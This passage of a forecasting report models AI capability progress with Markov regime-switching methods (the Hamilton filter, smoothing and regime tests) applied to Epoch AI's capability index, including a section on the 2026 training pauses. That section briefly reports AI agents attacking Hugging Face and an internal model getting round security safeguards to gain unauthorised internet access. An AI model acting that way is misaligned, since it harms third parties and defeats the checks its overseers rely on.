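| 6 (catch-up) | +8 | 2 | About six weeks |
| 4 (same as normal) | 0 | 10 | 7.5 months |
| 3 (scarring) | −4 | 14 | 10.5 months |

A full recovery would require post-recovery growth of 6.5 points a quarter. In every row, growth eventually returns to 4 points, so the loss is a lower level of capability, not a permanently lower growth rate.

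These figures compare a disruption with normal scaling that nothing else interrupts. But in the model, every normal quarter carries a 4% risk of a stall, and that risk is absent during a disruption and its aftermath. We can allow for this by comparing two forecasts that start from different regimes. Let hᵢ be the average lasting difference in the ECI from starting in regime i instead of in normal scaling. It satisfies

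hᵢ = gᵢ − ḡ + Σⱼ pᵢⱼhⱼ, with h = 0 for normal scaling

where gᵢ is growth in regime i and ḡ is the long-run average of 3.31. The solution for a stall is −18.6 points. For a disruption it is +2.6, meaning that a disruption would leave AI more capable in the long run than normal scaling would.

That result is not credible. It arises mainly because a disruption in this matrix prevents stalls for more than six quarters. If post-recovery could also turn into a stall, with a 4% quarterly probability taken from the chance of returning to normal, the gain would become a loss of about 0.1 points. With the original matrix and no catch-up, this method gives a lasting loss of 4.8 points instead of 10. Setting a transition probability to zero to save a parameter can therefore change the conclusion, so each zero is worth checking in this way.

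### What economists have learned about recoveries

Milton Friedman proposed the best-known model of full recovery in the 1960s. He compared output to a string stretched along the underside of a board and plucked downwards at irregular intervals. After each pluck, the string springs back to the board. The depth of a recession therefore predicts the strength of the recovery, but the strength of an expansion does not predict the next recession. For AI, the board would be the capability developers could reach with the available chips and ideas. If chip factories and university research kept going during a halt to training, the board would keep rising, and developers could return to it quickly once training resumed.

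The four-state matrix cannot reproduce Friedman's pattern, because the average catch-up in the post-recovery regime is 8 points however long the disruption lasted. A one-quarter disruption puts capability only 4 points below its old path, so the average catch-up lifts it above that path. This would be common, since 40% of disruptions in the matrix last only one quarter. A six-quarter disruption puts capability 24 points below its old path, and the average catch-up regains only 8.

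Chang-Jin Kim, James Morley and Jeremy Piger addressed this in *Nonlinearity and the Permanent Effects of Recessions* (2005). Their bounce-back model raises growth in proportion to the number of recent quarters spent in recession. Applied to AI disruptions, a simple version is

yₜ = m − dSₜ + b(Sₜ₋₁ + Sₜ₋₂ + … + Sₜ₋₆) + εₜ

Here m is normal growth, Sₜ is 1 in a disrupted quarter and 0 otherwise, and d is the immediate loss. Each disrupted quarter adds b points to growth in each of the next six quarters. If d is 4 and b is 0.5, each disrupted quarter lowers growth by 4 points, of which 3 are regained over the next six quarters. A one-quarter disruption therefore causes a lasting loss of 1 point, and a six-quarter disruption causes a lasting loss of 6.

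This version also needs fewer parameters. With normal, stalled and disrupted regimes plus a bounce-back term, it has 11 before any restrictions, compared with 17 for four unrestricted states. The analyst still has to choose the length of the bounce-back window, and the formula assumes that recovery is always proportional to the disruption's length.

Kim, Morley and Piger found that US output bounced back strongly after recessions, with small permanent effects, whereas Hamilton's two-state model had implied a permanent loss of about 3%. They found larger permanent effects in other countries. Boldin's estimates also suggest a strong recovery. By a rough calculation that ignores the carry-over terms in his model, an average recession puts output about 4.8% below its normal path, and the rapid-recovery phase regains about 4.2%. The share regained is close to the 80% assumed in the illustrative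 AI matrix. But there is no direct evidence that AI progress would recover as US output does, and studies of wars and depressions suggest that recovery from larger disasters is often less complete.

Recoveries can also differ within one country. Yunjong Eo and James Morley's *Why Has the U.S. Economy Stagnated since the Great Recession?* uses a model with two kinds of recession: L-shaped ones, which permanently lower the level of output, and U-shaped ones, from which output recovers. AI disruptions might divide in the same way. A pause that leaves staff and data centres in place might cause a U-shaped disruption, while a war that destroys chip factories is more likely to cause an L-shaped one. Separating the two would require another state, which would have to be estimated from even fewer examples.

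Eo and Morley also allowed trend growth to change. They concluded that the 2007–09 recession had mostly temporary effects, and that output later settled on a lower path because productivity growth had already begun to slow before the recession. An analyst could similarly misread AI progress. If progress were slow after a chip shortage, the analyst could easily attribute this to scarring from the shortage when the main training method had already been yielding smaller gains before it.

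### Why compute can fall when capability does not

Compute in use falls if a war destroys data centres, if a government orders them to shut down, or if chips fail faster than new ones arrive. But a trained model is a file that its developer can copy and store cheaply, so the best existing model remains available even when nobody can train a better one. Frontier capability would fall only if developers withdrew or lost their best models, and an index of record scores would not fall even then.

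For this reason the matrix sets growth in a disruption at zero, whereas a version for total compute might need a negative number. This also makes disruptions hard to distinguish from stalls in the ECI, because growth in the stalled regime is only 0.5 points a quarter. If quarterly errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, zero measured growth in a quarter is only about 3% more likely in a disruption than in a stall. To tell them apart, a forecaster needs a second series, such as compute in use, or a dated record of shocks.

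### From slower compute to a slower time horizon

A shock to compute will also affect capability, though not necessarily one for one. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker derive a relationship in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start by assuming that the time horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, A:

Y = F(AC)

If e is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in training compute, then

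growth of Y = e × (growth of C + growth of A)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use their own compute, E. More compute speeds up this research, but each improvement may make the next one harder to find. In the paper's model, algorithmic growth eventually settles at a fixed multiple, r, of growth in experimental compute:

growth of A = r × growth of E

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, as the paper assumes, the two equations combine to give

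growth of Y = e(1 + r) × growth of compute

Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. With r fixed, this is possible only if e was constant, so the horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth. In a version of the model where algorithms also depend on human labour, and staff numbers keep growing as before, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

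The paper tests whether e is constant using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, each of which contains models of different sizes trained with the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after also adjusting for how efficiently the models used their training compute. But most of these horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, the evidence covers only two families, and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

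The researchers then applied the formula to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They assumed that growth after 2030 stays at the rate projected for 2029–30. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, it would reach the same milestone seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon is further from one month, so more of the remaining progress happens at the slower rate. In a version where returns to compute decline, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% grows from two years to seven.

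A switching model can use the same rule for each regime. In the earlier two-state example, compute grows fivefold a year normally and 1.6-fold a year in a stall. Its logarithmic growth rate in the stall is 29% of normal, so a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double about every two years. A 20-month stall, the average length in the four-state matrix, would delay later milestones by about 14 months.

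The rule fits a sudden disruption less well, because it describes growth after research has had time to adjust. Researchers who lose access to new chips can still run experiments on the old ones. The paper estimates that half of the adjustment takes a matter of months at recent growth rates, and somewhat longer when compute slows. A compute freeze of only a quarter or two would therefore reduce capability growth by less than the rule implies. The ECI growth rate of zero in the matrix fits a complete halt to training better than a shortage of new chips.

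The paper rules out a software-only singularity by assuming that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic research. If AI systems could do much more of that research with the same hardware, algorithms might keep improving quickly while compute was flat. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The acceleration in the time horizon since 2024 also weakens the derivation's assumption of steady growth. Proportionality is still a reasonable starting assumption for a long stall in compute, but forecasters should give some weight to a smaller effect.

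### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, so the definition of a disruption can be tested on real events. OpenAI acted first, after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence indicated that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones continued, and many other Astra workloads were waiting for stronger security.

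OpenAI stopped work again in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported at the time that OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident of additional safeguards. The company also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, describes the September pause in the past tense and says it came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no end date.

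On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that no specific incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

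| Start | What the company held back | Stated length | ECI points lost if the whole frontier had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | 0.6 |
| September 2026, OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not stated | Unknown |
| November 2026, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | At least 1.8 |

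The last column uses normal growth of 4 points a quarter. Even the figure for Anthropic is small compared with the errors in individual ECI scores. A halt to training is one of the causes that define the disrupted regime, but the known pauses were too short and covered too little of the industry to hold the industry's growth near zero for a quarter. OpenAI's September pause could qualify as a disruption in a series for OpenAI alone, depending on how long it lasted.

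The stated lengths are also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The blogger still believes the schedule moved, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

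### One laboratory and the industry frontier

Whether a pause affects an industry-wide index depends on who pauses and how far behind the next developer is. Suppose two laboratories improve at the same steady rate and release models continuously. A pause by the follower doesn't affect the frontier, but if the leader pauses, the frontier stays flat until the leader resumes or the follower overtakes it. The leader's pause therefore causes a lasting delay to the frontier equal to the length of the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter.

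Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the main Chinese developers. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week pause would delay the frontier by six weeks, while a one-year pause would delay it by only three months. If every US company stopped, Chinese developers would limit the loss to 8 to 16 ECI points at normal growth. Rivals therefore reduce the delay from long pauses more than from short ones, although a long pause by the leader might slow them too, because followers learn from leaders.

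Releases are irregular, and a company can keep selling new models while it delays the next training run. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two further models on 9 November. Any effect of the pretraining delay on the ECI would come later, when the postponed model would otherwise have been ready.

Even a small delay can then look like a disruption. Suppose one new record normally arrives at a random date each quarter and adds 4 points. If a laboratory postpones one of these record-setting releases by six weeks, the release has a 46% chance of falling into the following quarter. The index would then show growth of 0 and 8 points instead of 4 and 4, which resembles a disruption followed by strong catch-up.

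Data series for individual companies would show pauses more clearly. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress in perplexity over time, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A forecaster could compare the company's pace before, during and after a pause, although OpenAI would still control the data.

The probability of an industry-wide disruption depends mainly on shocks that hit many developers at once. If three leading laboratories each paused independently in one quarter out of 20, all three would pause together in only one quarter out of 8,000. The 2% chance in the matrix makes sense only if pauses have a common cause, such as a chip shortage, a war or a government order, or spread from one company to another. OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions in 2026 were not entirely independent, since both followed months of public concern about AI agents exceeding their instructions. But Anthropic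 was still releasing models in the month OpenAI stopped training.

### Do pauses lead to catch-up or scarring?

A paused laboratory keeps its models, staff and chips, and its researchers can plan later runs, which makes catch-up more likely. But the laboratory cannot recover unused computing time, and the safety measures it adopts during a pause can remain in force afterwards.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors (inference means running a model, including during reinforcement learning). If that overhead applied to all of its compute, OpenAI would lose about six weeks of growth, assuming compute grows fivefold a year. The loss would occur only once, because compute would keep growing at the same rate from a slightly lower level. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment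 work and is moving over 100 more. This may leave fewer people to improve capabilities.

A waiting period could have a more persistent effect. Lotz reports that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier laboratory. If each generation took six months to build and work on it could not start until the wait was over, growth would be about 7% slower with the 14-day wait and 25% to 33% slower with the longer one. The true effect would probably be smaller, because companies work on several generations at once. But such a rule would lower the growth rate of normal scaling for as long as it was in force, so a forecaster should not model it as a temporary disruption.

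## Inferring the current state with the Hamilton filter

When there is little progress in a quarter, a forecaster has to judge whether a stall has begun or a release was only delayed. One quarter's growth is not enough to tell, because good and bad quarters occur in both normal scaling and stalls. The Hamilton filter combines the new growth figure with the evidence from earlier quarters to calculate the filtered probability of each regime, which is its probability given only the data up to that date.

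### Predict, weigh and rescale

The filter requires values for the model's parameters, which we treat as known for now. Let f be last quarter's filtered probability of regime 1. The filter processes each new quarter in three steps.

1. **Predict.** Before looking at the new figure, use the transition matrix to find the probability of regime 1 this quarter: q = p₁₁f + (1 − p₂₂)(1 − f).
2. **Weigh.** Calculate how likely each regime makes the new figure, y. For normally distributed errors this is the density η = exp(−(y − m)²/2σ²)/(σ√2π), where m is the regime's mean growth. Multiply each density by the predicted probability of its regime, which gives qη₁ and (1 − q)η₂.
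3. **Rescale.** The two products do not add up to one, so divide each by their sum. The new filtered probability of regime 1 is qη₁/[qη₁ + (1 − q)η₂].

The result becomes f for the next quarter. The arithmetic is shorter with odds, because the new odds of regime 1 are the predicted odds, q/(1 − q), times the likelihood ratio, η₁/η₂. With more than two regimes, the steps are the same, but each regime's predicted probability is a sum over all the regimes that could lead to it.

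The first quarter has no earlier probability to start from. Hamilton gives three options for the starting value: the long-run share of time spent in each regime, one half, or a value estimated along with the other parameters.

### The frontier ECI, quarter by quarter

The example uses the best ECI score at the end of each quarter from early 2023. Most of the values come from the table behind Epoch AI's analysis of how long GPT-4 led the index. The last two come from later editions.

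The parameters are assumptions. Growth averages 4 points a quarter in normal scaling ("fast") and 0.5 points in a stall, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5. The probability of staying in the same state from one quarter to the next is 0.95 for fast and 0.85 for stalled, so λ is 0.80. The long-run share of fast quarters is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, which is also the starting probability of the fast state.

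With these values the prediction step simplifies to q = 0.15 + 0.80f. The likelihood ratio of fast to stalled for a gain of y points is

exp([(y − 0.5)² − (y − 4)²]/4.5) = exp((7y − 15.75)/4.5)

The likelihood ratio equals one at a gain of 2.25 points, halfway between the two means. Larger gains favour the fast regime and smaller ones favour a stall.

| Quarter | Best ECI | Gain | Likelihood ratio | Predicted fast | Filtered fast | Smoothed fast |
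|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 125.8 | – | – | – | 0.75 (assumed) | – |
| Q2 2023 | 125.8 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Q3 2023 | 125.8 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Q4 2023 | 125.8 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Q1 2024 | 126.9 | 1.1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Q2 2024 | 130.0 | 3.1 | 3.75 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Q3 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 868 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
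| Q4 2024 | 142.7 | 6.1 | 399 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Q1 2025 | 144.9 | 2.2 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Q2 2025 | 148.0 | 3.1 | 3.75 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Q3 2025 | 150.0 | 2.0 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Q4 2025 | 154.7 | 4.7 | 45 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Q1 2026 | 157.9 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Q2 2026 | 162.5 | 4.6 | 39 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Q3 2026 | 167 | 4.5 | 33 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

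Four of these quarters show how the calculation works.

**In Q2 2023 the gain was 0.** The predicted probability of the fast regime is 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.75. A gain of zero has a density of 0.0076 in the fast regime and 0.2516 in a stall. Multiplying each regime's predicted probability by its density gives 0.75 × 0.0076 = 0.0057 for the fast regime and 0.25 × 0.2516 = 0.0629 for a stall, which sum to 0.0686. The filtered probability of the fast regime is therefore 0.0057/0.0686, or 0.08.

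**Q2 2024, gain 3.1.** The previous filtered probability is 0.030, so the predicted probability is 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.030 = 0.174, or odds of 0.210. The likelihood ratio is exp(5.95/4.5) = 3.75. The new odds are 0.210 × 3.75 = 0.789, which is a probability of 0.789/1.789 = 0.44.

In Q3 2024 the gain is 6.6. The predicted probability is 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.441 = 0.503, or odds of 1.01 to 1. The likelihood ratio is exp(30.45/4.5) = 868, which raises the odds to about 878 to 1 and the probability to 0.999.

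In Q1 2025, the gain was 2.2. The predicted probability is 0.950, or odds of 18.96. The likelihood ratio is exp(−0.35/4.5) = 0.925, which lowers the odds to 17.5 and the probability to 0.946.

Small revisions to the scores can change which regime is more probable when the probabilities are close. The table shows a gain of 1.1 points for the first quarter of 2024, but the gain is 0.8 in an older edition and 0.3 in Epoch AI's September 2026 edition. If we run the filter on the September scores, the probability of the fast regime in the second quarter of 2024 is 0.56 instead of 0.44. Mixing editions matters less at the end of the series. The table's gain for the second quarter of 2026 is 4.6 points because it mixes editions. The gain is 3.4 within the edition that supplies most of the table and 3.9 within the September edition, but the probability of the fast regime is at least 0.99 with any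 of these gains.

### How quickly the filter responds

One ordinary quarter barely changes a probability that is already close to one. In the first quarter of 2025, growth fell from 6.1 points to 2.2, but the probability of the fast state fell only from 1.00 to 0.95. Nearly all of that drop came from the prediction step, which allows for a 5% chance that a stall begins in any fast quarter. Growth was close to the 2.25-point threshold, so it provided almost no information about the current state.

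A clear switch takes one or two quarters to show. Suppose growth has been exactly 0.5 points a quarter for some time and then rises to 4. The probability of the fast regime goes from 0.01 to 0.74 in the first quarter and 0.98 in the second. If growth instead drops from 4 points to 0.5, the probability falls from nearly 1 to 0.54 and then 0.08. The filter is slower to register a stall because the fast regime is more persistent, so one bad quarter has to outweigh higher predicted odds that the regime has continued.

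These are large changes in growth. If the slow regime's mean were 2 points instead of 0.5, a slowdown from 4 to 2 would lower the probability of the fast regime to 0.83 in the first quarter, 0.65 in the second and 0.45 in the third. Progress could therefore have halved for nine months before the filter gave the slow regime a probability above one half.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports faster detection in simulations, where its method reliably found a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. But the method searched for a single break in synthetic data, which is more regular than real releases. The quarterly filter also receives only one observation every three months.

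The filter is also sensitive to release dates. The gain in early 2025 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Epoch AI dates to 31 March in its September edition but to 9 April in an older one. With the April date, the first quarter's gain becomes 0 and the second quarter's becomes 5.3. The probability of the fast regime would then fall to 0.36 at the end of March, a false alarm, and recover to 0.99 by the end of June.

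A two-regime filter also cannot identify a third regime. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new ECI record of 174, a gain of 7 points over the 167 in the table in half a quarter. The filter would put the probability of fast at almost exactly 1, although 7 points is two standard deviations above the fast regime's mean. An analyst who looked only at the probability would miss this poor fit, but it would show in the sum from the rescaling step, which would be about 0.03, compared with more than 0.2 in each of the previous three quarters. A series of such low values would suggest that the model needs a faster regime.

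The jump from 167 to 174 may partly reflect a change of method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes Epoch AI's new method for calculating the index, which is meant to give better-justified margins of error. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argues that the new scores depend on how the method treats perfect benchmark results. Anyone extending the series should recalculate all of it using a single edition of the index.

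### Smoothing

Filtered probabilities for each quarter use only the evidence available at its end. Smoothed probabilities use the whole series, so they are better for dating past changes. Hamilton credits Chang-Jin Kim with an efficient algorithm for computing smoothed probabilities, which starts from the last quarter and works backwards.

In the second quarter of 2024, the filtered probability of the fast regime was 0.44, or odds of 0.79. The next quarter's gain of 6.6 points made it almost certain that the fast regime held by then. A fast quarter leads to another with probability 0.95, whereas a stalled quarter leads to a fast one with probability 0.15. Knowing that the next quarter was fast therefore multiplies the second quarter's odds by 0.95/0.15, or 6.3, which raises them to 5.0, a probability of 0.83.

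When the next quarter's regime is less certain, the calculation averages over both possibilities:

smoothed fₜ = fₜ × [p₁₁ × Sₜ₊₁/qₜ₊₁ + p₁₂ × (1 − Sₜ₊₁)/(1 − qₜ₊₁)]

Here fₜ is the filtered probability of regime 1 in quarter t, and qₜ₊₁ and Sₜ₊₁ are the predicted and smoothed probabilities of regime 1 in quarter t+1.

In the smoothed series, the switch falls in the second quarter of 2024, which agrees with the April 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI found by fitting line segments. Smoothing also raises the probability of the fast regime in the third quarter of 2025 from 0.90 to 0.98, because growth picked up again afterwards.

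The filtered and smoothed probabilities are equal in the final quarter because no later data exist, so smoothing cannot help with judging the current state. A chart of smoothed probabilities also makes past states look easier to identify than they were at the time. At the end of June 2024, a forecaster using this model would have thought a stall slightly more likely than not.

Even the filtered column uses information that was not available in real time, because its scores come from 2026 editions and its parameters were chosen with knowledge of the whole series. A fair test of the filter would use only the scores and parameter estimates available at each date.

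### GPT-4's lead and the stall of 2023

The filter puts the probability of a stall in the second half of 2023 close to 1, but the best score stayed flat because GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals when OpenAI released it. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that no later model has led the index for much more than three months. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks.

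Other companies' models kept improving during that year. In Epoch AI's September data, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 114.7 in May 2023, Anthropic's Claude Instant 121.1 in August and Claude 3 Opus 126.5 in February 2024. The best score from a company other than OpenAI rose by almost 4 points a quarter, about the rate of the fast regime. This suggests that the industry as a whole did not stall in 2023. It does not prove that frontier research was equally fast, because catching up is probably easier than advancing the frontier and the 90% interval for PaLM 2-L runs from 106 to 127.

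All three quarters of zero growth in 2023 also come from the same GPT-4 score, but the filter multiplies the odds by 0.030 three times, as if each quarter supplied separate evidence. If that score was an overestimate, one error produced all three zeros. Replacing it with the June version's score of 121.9 would raise growth in the first quarter of 2024 from 1.1 points to 5.0, and the filtered probability of the fast state at that quarter's end from 0.03 to 0.93.

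Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases alone can look like faster progress when an analyst carries the best score forward from day to day. Part of the difference between 2023 and later years may therefore come from companies releasing more models.

The filter's result also depends on the slow regime's mean. Epoch AI's September analysis fits a steady trend of 6 points a year, or 1.5 a quarter, to frontier models without reasoning. This is below the 2.25-point threshold, so a quarter of growth at that older pace has a likelihood ratio of 0.31 and counts as evidence for a stall. Because the filter has to assign every quarter to one of its regimes, a high probability of the slow regime does not show that progress has nearly stopped.

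### How much noise to assume

The assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points largely explains why the filter is so confident. If we double it to 3, the denominator in the likelihood ratio rises from 4.5 to 18. For the second quarter of 2023, the ratio becomes

exp(−15.75/18) = 0.417

With the larger error, the predicted odds are still 3, so the new odds are 1.25 and the probability of the fast state (normal scaling) is 0.56 rather than 0.08. After three quarters without a new record, the probability that the last one was fast is 0.26 rather than 0.01, and the probability that all three were is 0.18.

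A value of 3 is plausible for the early scores. In Epoch AI's September edition, GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 if the error is roughly normal. Claude 3 Opus's standard deviation is about 2.0. If the two errors were independent, the difference between the scores would have a standard deviation of about 3.5. The true standard deviation of the difference is probably lower, because errors in the shared benchmarks affect both models. For the leading models at the end of 2025 and in early 2026, the same calculation gives about 2.

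A better model would let the noise vary over time, using Epoch AI's margin of error for each score. The filter needs no other change, because the weighing step can use a different standard deviation each quarter.

### From the filter to parameter estimates

So far the parameters have been assumed, but the filter can also help estimate them. The sum in the rescaling step, 0.0686 in the first quarter, is the density the model assigned to that quarter's gain before it was observed. Multiplying these sums over all quarters gives the likelihood of the series.

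The likelihood of a long series is too small for a computer to store reliably, so analysts add logarithms instead. The 14 gains in the table have a log-likelihood of −27.5. Doubling the noise to 3, with everything else unchanged, lowers this to −32.1, which makes the series about 100 times less likely. A numerical optimiser repeats such comparisons, changing all the parameters until it finds no further improvement.

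This result does not settle the question of noise, because carrying GPT-4's score forward produces three gains of zero, which make the series look less noisy than the underlying measurements.

The filter also saves a lot of computation. Boldin writes the likelihood as a sum over every possible sequence of regimes. With two regimes and 14 quarters, there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, sequences, and each additional quarter doubles the number. The filter computes the same likelihood with four products per quarter, one for each possible transition.

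Boldin shows that, at a peak of the likelihood, each regime's mean growth must equal the average of all the observations, weighted by their smoothed probabilities of belonging to that regime. To check the assumed means, we can weight the 14 gains by the last column of the table. This gives 3.99 points for fast and 0.39 for stalled, close to the assumed 4 and 0.5. The matching estimate of the noise is 1.34.

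The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a common alternative to a general optimiser, works by repeating this update with new smoothed probabilities each time. The close match shows that the assumed means suit this series, but those means are not independent of it. The transition probabilities are much harder to estimate because the series contains only one apparent switch.

### When estimation fails

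An optimiser climbs from its starting point to a nearby peak of the likelihood, which may not be the highest. In Boldin's revised US data, the two rival peaks each had a log-likelihood of −175.6, only slightly above the −177.7 of the peak that matched ordinary recessions. After he extended the sample to 1994, one solution gave the low-growth regime a probability above one half only in the three quarters when output fell by more than 2%.

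A similar mistake is easy to make with the ECI series. Its two largest gains, 6.6 and 6.1 points, came in consecutive quarters in late 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. A search that started with one regime near 6 points and the other near 2 might identify a short burst of fast growth between two long periods of ordinary growth. The fast regime would then describe a one-time gain, and the slow regime would include both the flat year of 2023 and the strong growth of 2026.

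Boldin recommends trying many starting values and checking whether each solution is plausible. He also re-estimates the model over different sample periods and gives more weight to stable parameters than to a slightly better fit. With 14 observations, dropping one or two quarters at a time can test whether the parameters are stable.

A more extreme failure can occur if each regime has its own error size. Suppose one regime covers only the third quarter of 2024 and has a mean of exactly 6.6. The density at that point is 0.4/σ, which rises from 0.27 to 40 as σ falls from 1.5 to 0.01. The density has no upper limit, so the optimiser can keep raising the likelihood by shrinking σ towards zero. The resulting regime describes a single data point and is useless for forecasting.

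Record scores make this problem worse because they produce repeated values. A regime with a mean of zero fits all three flat quarters of 2023 perfectly, and each tenfold cut in its σ raises the log-likelihood by 6.9. Boldin found runaway fits like this when he let both the error size and the carry-over terms differ between regimes. In several cases, the likelihood was implausibly high after 200 iterations and the search still had not converged. The usual remedies are to give all regimes the same σ, as in the example here, or to set a minimum σ.

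Swapped labels are easier to deal with. The likelihood doesn't depend on which regime is numbered 1, so swapping all the parameters of two regimes gives an equally good fit. The likelihood has two equivalent peaks with two regimes, six with three and 24 with four. This is harmless in a single estimate, but an analyst who averages repeated estimates may mix the labels. If half the estimates put fast growth first and half put it second, both regimes appear to have the same mean of 2.25 points.

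Requiring one mean to be larger than the other prevents this in a two-state model, and Boldin imposes such an order. The rule works less well when two regimes have similar growth, such as the stalled and disrupted states with 0.5 and 0 points a quarter, because sampling error could easily reverse their order. Restricting the transitions is more reliable there, for example by allowing only the disrupted state to lead to post-recovery.

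Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with a prior distribution for the parameters, needs the same care. Hamilton describes the Gibbs sampler, which alternates many times between drawing parameter values given a history of regimes and drawing a new history given those values. The regime labels can switch partway through the sampling. A prior can keep σ away from zero and make implausible peaks less likely, which is useful with so few observations. Boldin objects that the results may then depend on the prior and not on the data. With an AI series this short, a forecaster should expect this and report results under several priors.

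## Testing for regimes and setting transition probabilities from few switches

The Hamilton filter sorts every quarter into the regimes the analyst has specified, even if growth has followed a single regime with ordinary noise. The analyst therefore needs separate evidence that two regimes describe the data better than one. The standard test for this comparison is invalid here, and the valid alternatives work best with long series. The AI series is short and contains one apparent switch, so its transition probabilities depend largely on prior judgement.

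### Why the likelihood-ratio test fails

A likelihood-ratio test fits both models and doubles the difference between their log-likelihoods. If the simpler model is true, the result normally follows a chi-squared distribution that depends only on the number of extra parameters. An unusually large result is evidence against the simpler model.

For the 14 quarterly ECI gains in the filter example, the best single-regime model has a mean of 2.94 points and a standard deviation of 2.11. Its log-likelihood is −30.3, compared with −27.5 for the two-regime model, so the likelihood-ratio statistic is a little under 6. Fitting the two-regime parameters instead of assuming them would raise the statistic slightly, and estimating the starting regime as well would raise it to about 10.

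The two-regime model adds a second mean and two staying probabilities. With three extra parameters, the 5% critical value is 7.8, so a statistic just under 6 would not reject the single regime. But the staying probabilities have no effect if there is only one regime, so an analyst might count only the second mean. The critical value would then be 3.8, and the same statistic would reject the single regime.

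Neither critical value is correct, because the chi-squared distribution relies on a likelihood shaped like a rounded peak, and the likelihood here is flat in some directions. If both regimes have a mean of 2.94, every pair of staying probabilities gives the same predictions, so the data cannot determine those probabilities. Hamilton notes that the estimate of a staying probability then does not converge to a definite number.

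Another problem arises when the two means are equal. A small rise in one then changes the fit in nearly the same way as a small rise in the other, so the data cannot separate the two changes. The information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak, is then singular, and the usual formulas no longer hold. *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models* (2023) describes both problems as well recognised. Boldin points out that they also arise in tests of two regimes against three.

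### Valid tests and the data they need

Bruce Hansen proposed the first remedy in 1992. His test fixes the staying probabilities and the second regime's mean and standard deviation at trial values, calculates a standardised likelihood ratio, and repeats this over a grid, taking the largest ratio as the test statistic (Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour, 2024, *MSTest*). With 20 values for each of the four parameters, the grid has 160,000 points. The test also gives only an upper bound on how often chance would produce such a large statistic, so it can miss regimes that exist.

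René Garcia reduced the computation by searching over the staying probabilities alone. His critical values are higher than the usual ones. For a model with one carry-over term, Diebold and Rudebusch report that the 1% value is never greater than 12, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary chi-squared distribution with one extra parameter. Garcia's approach excludes staying probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which is awkward for AI because if the fast regime has never ended, the best-fitting probability of staying in it is exactly 1. Other econometricians have questioned whether his distribution applies to Markov-switching models at all.

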